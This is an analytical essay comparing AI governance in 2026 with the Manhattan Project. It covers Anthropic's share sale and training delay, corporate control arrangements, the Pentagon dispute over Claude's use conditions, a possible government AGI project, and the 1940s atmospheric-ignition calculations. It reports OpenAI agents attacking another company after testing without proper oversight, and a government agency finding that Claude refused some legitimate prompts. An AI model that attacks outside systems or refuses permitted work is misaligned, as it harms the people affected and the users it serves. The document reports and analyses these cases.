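In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his doctoral student Idan Reiter look at companies that gave somebody the power to override investors for the sake of a mission. Fortune (2026) counts only three such companies, of which one failed spectacularly, OpenAI "already melted down once", and Anthropic was about to go public. Fried thinks OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did not solve the underlying problem. Three companies are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that such arrangements work best when the mission does not conflict with investors' interests.

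Employees can also push a company toward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quoted at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says the other companies take an interest in a practice once a few recruits have done this. Mowshowitz likes the approach but suspects that some recruits say what Anthropic wants to hear. Engineers with scarce skills can make a company more or less careful, and owning a lot of its stock probably inclines them toward less caution.

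### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the share sale, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and that it moved more than 100 technical employees from developing models to projects that included alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that he wanted to hold the company to a "higher standard of safety".

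Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as saying that "a six-week delay is very substantial". Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how fast AI will develop, think the delay will barely change when AI becomes dangerous. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives their median estimate as a postponement of two or three days and adds that their forecasting model probably understates it slightly.

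The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues while the big training run waits. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop later ones. If it did this throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, the forecasters expect a longer delay, of about two weeks for AI that fully automates AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland warns that all these figures are very uncertain.

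Amodei and the forecasters are measuring different things. Six weeks is a long time for a company whose rivals release models every few weeks, and a hundred engineers can do a lot of safety work in that time whether or not the date of superintelligence moves. But Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China, which is far more than a voluntary delay by one company.

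The delay does show that outside shareholders could not, or did not, stop a newly listed company from slowing down. Anthropic had gone a little further than investors might have expected from its filing. Mowshowitz read the filing as saying that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, the company would slow the pace of AI only together with the rest of the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) cites an earlier statement by the company that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but achieve little else.

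The delay was an easy test, though. Anthropic had just received the proceeds of the largest share sale in history, its existing products stayed on the market, and customers had little time to leave in six weeks. Sharma asks whether the authority to pause would survive a missed revenue target, and the events of November don't show whether it would. A harder test would be a year-long delay while OpenAI sold a visibly better product and another computing bill came due.

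### Are the warnings good for business?

Critics of Anthropic's warnings have two different suspicions, which are easy to confuse because both concern money.

A company may benefit from warning about the dangers of AI. *AI Governance*, by the investment firm Variant, notes that when Anthropic called for a way to slow AI development, it was the most valuable AI laboratory in the world and about to go public. If every laboratory slowed down, Anthropic's competitors would stay behind it. Warnings also advertise the product, since calling a model potentially dangerous implies that it is powerful.

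The other is that the company believes its warnings but puts money first. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar David Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but thinks Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can never align. In September he observed that Amodei was very concerned about AI's dangers yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

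A delay that Anthropic imposes only on itself is poor evidence for Variant's suspicion, because it slows the company without slowing its competitors. Amodei's views on the law don't fit the suspicion very well either. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and he says that a company that complies with AI regulation should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would ask for the opposite. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, also rejects the idea that Amodei is protecting his market position, and sees him as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming. Amodei himself acknowledges the accusations of hype and regulatory capture in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

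Karpf's point is harder to dismiss. Anthropic sold its shares before it announced the delay. The order may be innocent, since a company with more cash can better afford to wait. But even sincere people can run a company that goes too fast, as Amodei's own remark about a race to the bottom implies. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, while Mowshowitz concludes that it does so only sometimes.

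Whether Amodei is sincere matters less than whether he is right, as with Arthur Compton's alarm about a German bomb. The way to check a warning about AI is to have people outside the company that sells the models test them. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. OpenAI has echoed his call for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Karpf answers that outside monitors change nothing unless a government can punish the company for what they find, as it can with a bank.

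### Lawsuits and disclosure

Frontier companies already face some outside checks that the Manhattan Project escaped. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. In the 1940s the government released radioactive iodine over people living near Hanford, and it did not make documents about this public until 1986.

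In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company. About four months later, California responded by suing both OpenAI and the foundation that is supposed to restrain it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

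The state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance law, which lets officials act against something that harms the community. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) notes that the allegations include deceptive claims about safety. Penalties under the unfair competition law are capped at $2,500 per violation, which is trivial for OpenAI unless a court counts very many violations. An injunction could hurt more because it could force the company to change how it works.

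Attorney General Rob Bonta blames commercial pressure for the attack. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that it resulted from a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and that it was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. No court has yet ruled on the claims, and Bonta will have to show that OpenAI took the risk knowingly. Still, Groves openly put speed ahead of safety, and no attorney general could have sued him for it.

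Selling shares to the public also has drawbacks for a company. Bostrom's list includes compulsory disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, activist investors and more lawsuits. Several of these benefit everyone else. For example, a listed company that hides a serious safety problem risks a suit from its own shareholders when the news comes out and the share price falls.

But securities law exists to protect investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Lichtenberg notes that it does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though Mowshowitz finds the treatment brief and thinks the company played down the danger. Disclosure may also speed up a race, since rivals read the filings.

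Lawsuits also come after the harm, and they give a company little extra reason to prevent a disaster too large for it to pay for.

### Would widely held shares be safer than a state project?

Bostrom, who helped devise the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, thinks investors could be part of the solution. Under his proposal, open global investment, one or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by their home government, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. He intends it for the period before full superintelligence, and claims only that it looks better than the realistic alternatives, including a Manhattan Project for AGI.

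Part of the case for open investment is fairness. A purely American government project would leave out the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. Bostrom compares such a project with open investment using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. If 4.2% of the world's people shared the project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stocks, so open investment is somewhat less unequal, although both figures are very bad.

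The arguments that bear on safety are these:

- Foreign powers with shares in an American company would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.
- The company and the government could each refuse to go ahead, whereas a state project answers only to the state.
- A company works among courts, journalists and shareholders, and a secret project does not.
- A small group would find it harder to use AGI to seize power.

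History supports the second argument. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress abolished it in 1974, largely because the two jobs conflicted. The leaking tanks at Hanford suggest that a government can be stricter with a company's reactor than with its own. The same could well be true of AI models.

The first argument is weaker. A Chinese state fund with 5% of Anthropic would get a share of the profits, but it would not get the model or any protection from an American army that used it. Its shares would also have value only while American courts enforced its rights, and a country with a decisive advantage could ignore those rights. Bostrom recognises this problem and suggests keeping some data centres abroad, or giving several foreign countries cryptographic keys so that enough of them together could shut the American ones down. It is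 hard to imagine Washington agreeing to that. Bostrom concedes that, at present, shares would not make America's rivals abandon their own projects and might only make those projects less urgent.

Bostrom's proposal also conflicts with the voting structures that companies have chosen. He wants foreign investors to have a say as well as a share of the profits, but at Anthropic they can buy only a share of the profits. If public shareholders' votes counted, impatient shareholders could use theirs to demand faster development. Removing those votes prevents this, but it also denies a say to everyone Bostrom hoped to include.

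Yet some of the shareholders without control have the least reason to race. A pension fund with equal stakes in all the leading AI companies gains little when one beats another, and it would lose everything in a large enough disaster. In the race model, enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success. This fund's enmity would be close to zero, and a leader with no enmity can take full precautions. Bostrom notes that three big asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies, and their funds hold shares in nearly all of them. These managers could in principle ask every AI company to slow down together, but antitrust lawyers might object, and founders with most of their wealth in one company can outvote them.

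Competition remains the biggest difficulty. Bostrom admits that a leading company has less room to pause when others are close behind, and that a company which refuses to sell something harmful may leave the sale to a rival. In one version of his proposal, the government avoids this problem by subsidizing a single company and obstructing all others, so that the chosen company could wait. This version would also look much like the state project he set out to avoid, with private shareholders added, and he doesn't choose between the two versions.

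In both versions, somebody outside the company has to be willing to stop it. Bostrom leaves the power to do so with the government, which could forbid unsafe products or even shut down development until the company met certain standards. But he also wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they will resist any attempt to seize the company. A long pause would also cut the value of their shares, so they would have the same reason to resist it.

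## Who decides how AGI is used, the company or the government?

DuPont helped build the atomic bomb but had no say in where it was dropped. The government owned the bomb and its plutonium, so the people and companies involved could only offer advice. A frontier AI company, by contrast, owns its models and can attach conditions to their use. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on two conditions that the American government would not accept, and the resulting case was still in court that November.

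### The scientists' advice in 1945

The physicist James Franck had joined the Chicago laboratory on condition that he could give senior officials his views on the bomb's use. In June 1945 he chaired the committee of seven scientists, including Leo Szilard, that wrote the Franck Report. They urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. They argued that a surprise attack would deprive the United States of the trust it needed for an agreement on international control, and would start an arms race in which the American lead could not last.

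Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see the secretary of war. A few days later four senior scientists advising the government, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, said they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems the bomb raised.

Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman, which 70 scientists signed. It asked him not to use the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them, and to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. The petition reached the secretary of war's office on 1 August, five days before Hiroshima, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

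The scientists disagreed about how to use the bomb. In a July poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory, 15% wanted to use it in whatever way was militarily most effective, while 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. But Truman didn't need their agreement. A scientist who objected could resign, as Joseph Rotblat had, but the Army would still have the bomb.

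### A launch and a release

Truman controlled the use of the atomic bomb less closely than people often assume. The order of 25 July 1945 let the air force drop further bombs as they became ready, and he does not seem to have chosen the date of the attack on Nagasaki. The day after that attack, he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express authority, so the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military.

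Today it means that nobody can stop the president from ordering a nuclear launch. An aide carries the "football", a case with the launch options, and the president carries the "biscuit", a card that proves his identity. With these he can order a launch from anywhere on earth without anyone else's agreement. Gibbons reports that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, that members of Congress have introduced bills to limit a first strike, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide.

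Gibbons sees a similar danger in AI companies, where one person, such as Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, can decide to release a model that may harm millions. Gibbons says the main difference is that the harm comes later, when people misuse the model on a large scale.

That delay gives other people a chance to act. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. It can't do this once it has published the weights, so releasing an open-weight model is more like a launch, at least in that it can't be undone. The intention is also different. A president who orders a launch means to kill people, whereas a company head who releases a model accepts a risk to the public in return for sales and whatever good the model does. This is closer to a drug company's decision to sell a new medicine, except that a drug company needs a regulator's approval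 first.

The remedy also differs, because Congress could limit the President, the only American who can order a nuclear launch, by requiring a second person to approve it. Requiring a second person's approval at OpenAI would not stop Anthropic, Google or a Chinese company from releasing something just as dangerous. Gibbons is right to worry about individuals with too much power, but several people hold power over AGI separately, and the least careful of them can do the damage regardless of limits on the others.

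### Anthropic's two conditions

A company keeps some power over a model after releasing it, because it can set terms for customers. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

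In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do in surveillance. In a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he cited records of Americans' movements and web browsing, which the government can buy without a warrant. Each record may be harmless on its own, but AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

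The Pentagon objected to any supplier setting such limits. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, also said Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. The Pentagon took this as a sign that the company might cut it off, although Amodei assured officials that Anthropic had no objection.

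The dispute then escalated quickly:

- **24 February.** Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or else invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
- **26 February.** Amodei refused, saying that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".
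- **27 February.** President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that evening.
- **3 March.** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy. The next morning Michael sent Amodei a message about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here".
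- **9 March.** Anthropic sued in two courts.

Amodei had already pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions under one of them. The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The appeals court ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling in detail.

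| | California, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252, for defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What must the government fear? | Sabotage or other subversion | Manipulation that could stop a product from working |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
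| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes |

The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on free speech. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. But on free speech, the California judge found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals court found that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

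The California court had good evidence. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum in which it complained, among other things, of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. By April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

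The courts also differed on how much control Anthropic has. The California court found that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or switch off a model it has delivered. Anthropic could hold the Pentagon to its two conditions only by contract. The appeals court answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI "trapped in amber".

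The appeals court had a point. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nobody showed that the company had meant any harm, but the agency still had a tool that would not do part of its job. An army that buys artillery shells doesn't face this problem, because a manufacturer can't train a shell to refuse certain targets.

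However, every AI company shapes its models by training them. If that is enough to make a supplier a risk, the government could designate any AI company as one. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, calls the precedent troubling for contractors in general.

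The designation is also narrower than Hegseth announced. The government's lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A ban on any business with Anthropic could have destroyed the company, because it rents computers from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have Pentagon contracts.

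On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

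### If a private company had built the bomb

Ben Thompson, of the technology newsletter Stratechery, used the nuclear comparison against Anthropic a few days after the February ultimatum. He took literally Amodei's remark that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". North Korea's nuclear weapons limit what the United States can do to it, whereas the United States had just bombed Iran, which has none. Thompson argued that if AI will matter as much as Amodei says, Anthropic is building a source of power that could rival the American military.

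Thompson concluded that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". He thought that either Anthropic would leave decisions about how to use its AI to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

This is a prediction about what governments do, based on the view that law rests on force. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), Thompson said he was not endorsing the Pentagon's conduct. So far his prediction has not come true. Nine months later Amodei still ran Anthropic, which had just sold $81 billion of shares, and the company was still fighting for its conditions in court. Thompson could reply that his argument concerns more powerful models, since he granted that those of early 2026 did not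 rival the military. But if AI is like the bomb, it is hard to see why the government should control Anthropic's models but not its competitors'.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, argued on moral grounds that elected leaders should decide how the military fights, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Thompson quotes this argument with approval. Luckey added that even simple conditions give a company a great deal of discretion, because somebody has to decide what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive". Anduril sells autonomous weapons, so he has an interest in the answer, but his point is a good one, because a company that interprets its own conditions during a war is taking part in military decisions.

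In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026), the venture investor Torenberg imagines a private company that has two atomic bombs ready in 1945. Truman wants to buy them to end the war. Oppenheimer, who runs the company, will sell them only for a demonstration in an uninhabited place, and will fit each bomb with a switch that disarms it near a city. The company keeps its own arsenal without these limits. Torenberg asks what Truman should do, and most people would probably not want him to accept these terms.

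Oppenheimer's terms in Torenberg's example are almost what the Franck Report recommended. Many people now think that advice was good, but the example is troubling because the people giving the advice could also have enforced it. The makers of a weapon aren't entitled to overrule an elected government just because they are right about the weapon.

But the example exaggerates what Anthropic could do. Claude has no hidden switch that Anthropic can use in a military operation, and the company had no monopoly. Hegseth said he had "many other vendors to choose from", and one of them signed within hours of the deadline. In practice, the Pentagon lost its preferred supplier for some tasks. Anthropic's refusal would be a real veto only if the company were so far ahead that no other model would do, a lead that every company racing to superintelligence would like to have.

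### The case for letting a company refuse

The strongest reply to Thompson and Luckey is that a government has three different options when a supplier refuses its terms: it can buy from someone else, punish the supplier, or force the supplier to work. Anthropic never disputed that the government could buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company, and the California court agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendor. If the elected government can switch suppliers, a refusal doesn't take military decisions away from it.

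The Manhattan Project offers a partial precedent. DuPont bargained hard over its own contract during World War II, and no one called it an enemy for doing so, but it set no conditions on the bomb's use.

A builder may also know things about a product that its customer doesn't. If Claude is likely to misidentify targets, the people who trained it are well placed to say so, and a company may reasonably refuse to sell it for targeting. Thompson considers this Anthropic's weakest argument because he suspects the company wants to set a precedent rather than report what the model can do. The argument also can't justify a permanent refusal, since better models might be reliable enough. Amodei accepted this when he offered to help the Pentagon with research on reliability.

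His argument about surveillance doesn't depend on the model making mistakes, since a perfectly reliable Claude would be better at watching Americans. Limiting the government to "all lawful uses" leaves the executive branch to interpret laws that Congress wrote before such surveillance was practical. Thompson concedes that the National Security Agency has interpreted them creatively in the past. He wants Congress to pass new surveillance laws and Anthropic to sell to the government, and says that if Congress won't act, the alternative is to let an unelected company executive decide. That is not quite right, because the government can still sign a contract with another company when one declines.

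A democracy loses little by letting a company refuse as long as there are other suppliers. If suppliers learned that refusing meant losing the rest of their government business, they would raise fewer honest objections with the Pentagon, which could do great harm. If one company ever had a decisive lead, no other supplier could take its place, and the government would have a much better claim to overrule it.

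### Is a government AGI project coming?

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would not leave decisions about AGI to companies for long, and that there would be some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd to trust a startup with superintelligence, and compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected the companies to agree, more or less voluntarily, to a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government, rather than be seized by the Army. The arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and the core researchers would move to a secure site.

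One reply is that most military technologies never had a Manhattan Project. Private companies made explosives, steel, aircraft and computers, and the government bought what it needed. Even the internet, which began with Pentagon money, was mostly the work of universities. Thompson's example is Robert Noyce, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, who would sell chips to the government but not design them exclusively for it. Only the commercial market was big enough to pay for the next generation of chips, and Thompson thinks this is even more true of AI.

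Aschenbrenner's defenders can answer that those technologies had no bottleneck a government could easily control. AGI depends on advanced chips, as the bomb depended on fissile material, and Washington already restricts chip sales. The government could also take control without owning anything, for instance by offering a company protection against foreign spies in return for a say in its decisions, or by threatening it. Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February without persuading it, but OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon.

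The government's most ambitious AI programme so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition", and the Energy Department posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", as Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* notes. But the mission pays for much more ordinary work: connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and automated experiments, and developing AI models for research in fields such as fusion and materials.

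In December 2025, the Energy Department announced a little over $320 million for this work, which is what the four biggest technology companies now spend on buildings and equipment in about four hours. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 organisations that agreed to take part. The order leaves the department to decide who will own and license inventions from the mission, and it doesn't give the government any company's frontier model. By contrast, the government owned everything that DuPont produced at Hanford.

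The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is even further from a takeover because its commitments are voluntary. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

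Under the Accord, companies still own their models and decide when to release them. If the auditors found serious problems and a company ignored them, it would be breaking a promise but not a law. Anthropic signed four days after an appeals court upheld its designation as a national security risk. The administration excludes the company from military contracts but relies on its cooperation in AI safety.

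Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so his forecast could still come true. A frightening incident or a sudden Chinese advance could change minds in Washington within weeks, as Pearl Harbor did in 1941. But at the end of 2026 the government is buying AI, restricting chips and asking companies for promises. Nobody has moved the researchers to a secure site, and the companies still choose what to build.

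### What a takeover would fix, and what it would make worse

A single government project could end the race between American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which would let it use its whole lead over China to work on safety. It could guard the weights with soldiers and counter-intelligence officers. Elected leaders, rather than a few founders with special shares, would decide what the AGI was used for.

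Some of these gains depend on funding. A government that took over the frontier companies would have to replace their sales revenue with tax money or keep selling their products, which would keep much of the pressure to release new models.

Secrecy would probably get worse. ZNetwork's *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* points out that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent. Szilard could not publish his petition, and the public could not debate the bomb because it did not know about it. Today, a researcher at a frontier company who finds a dangerous flaw can warn journalists, a state attorney general or a rival's safety team, though perhaps at some personal risk. In a classified project, the same warning could be a crime. Foreign governments would also know less about what the Americans were building, and might assume the worst.

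The greater danger is concentrated power. A president can already order a nuclear launch alone, but cannot govern the country with nuclear weapons. Governing requires soldiers, police officers, tax collectors and clerks, who can refuse an illegal order or at least carry it out slowly. AGI could do much of their work. A president who controlled it might need far fewer people's cooperation, and mass surveillance would help to find those who resisted. Anthropic's two conditions concern these uses, but the company could no longer insist on them if the government took it over.

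Private control is hardly safe either, because a chief executive with an obedient superintelligence could also threaten democracy. But at present a company needs the government's permission to operate, and the government needs a company's consent to get the model. A government takeover would remove the need for the company's consent, while a company that won so completely that the state depended on it would no longer need the government's permission.

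Congress could settle much of the dispute without taking over the AI companies. It could forbid mass surveillance with AI and set conditions for autonomous weapons, and those rules would bind both the Pentagon and every supplier. Congress set a precedent with atomic energy. In the months after Hiroshima, the War Department backed a bill that would have given the military a large role in the field. The scientists, now free to speak in public, campaigned against the bill, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead.

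## Could the builders know in advance what their invention would do?

Somebody has to decide that a new technology is safe to switch on, whether a company or a government controls it. The makers of the atomic bomb faced an extreme version of this decision in 1942, when one of them asked whether the explosion might set fire to the air.

### Would the air burn?

That summer Robert Oppenheimer met a few physicists at Berkeley to work on the theory of the bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, was already interested in a more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which would use the heat of an atomic explosion to make hydrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse too, and air is mostly nitrogen. Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere.

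Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men decided they had to press ahead because Germany might be building a bomb, but would try to quantify the risk at the same time. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, had meanwhile made a first estimate. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and quickly convincing Teller of this.

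A fire spreads only if burning releases heat faster than the heat escapes. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed, which requires extremely hot air. But air that hot also loses energy quickly. The nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them.

In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a secret report, LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), they estimated the chance of fusion from the size of the nucleus. They also assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the energy of the most favourable reaction.

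They then divided the energy lost by the energy gained and called the result the safety factor. If it fell below 1, the reaction could spread. The factor dropped as the air got hotter, but never below about 1.6, which it reached at roughly 100 billion degrees.

No bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature anyway. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered a ball of air 57 metres in radius. Heating it to 100 billion degrees would have required splitting every nucleus in well over a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, and the Trinity bomb split little more than a kilogram. X-rays escaping a ball that size would also take extra energy from the electrons, through an effect that Compton had discovered.

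Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured nitrogen fusion with a new accelerator, although nobody told them directly why the result mattered. They found that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed, so the safety margin was wider than it had calculated.

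These measurements came years after Trinity, and even LA-602 came a year after it. Participants disagreed about how sure they had been in July 1945. Bethe said he was completely certain and worried only that the bomb might fizzle. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the first test had involved longer extrapolations from known facts than a hydrogen bomb would. James Conant, a senior administrator of wartime science, watched the test and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected. Bethe was probably right to be confident, because physicists understood the repulsion between nuclei very well, even though they had not measured the fusion itself.

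### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth was more than three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth of Buck's.

Neither number seems to have come from a calculation. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 doesn't estimate the probability or provide any way to derive it. The report shows that the reaction cannot spread if certain assumptions hold, but not how likely those assumptions are to fail.

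Bethe gave two explanations for the figure. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000, when Kent contacted him through an intermediary, he suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". He had also told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations.

Kent thinks Compton probably said it, because he never corrected Buck. Compton had only three years to do so before he died in 1962, but most people would want to deny quickly that they had risked destroying the planet. If the quotation is accurate, it is better evidence of the risk Compton would accept than of the actual danger of igniting the atmosphere. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

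### The calculation that failed

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says that scientists had predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons but got 15, and that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles.

The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that after the 1954 test, American forces evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders, some of them gravely ill, but took two days to reach the worst-hit atolls. The fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September. Their boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the Navy had drawn to keep enemies from gathering information, without considering health.

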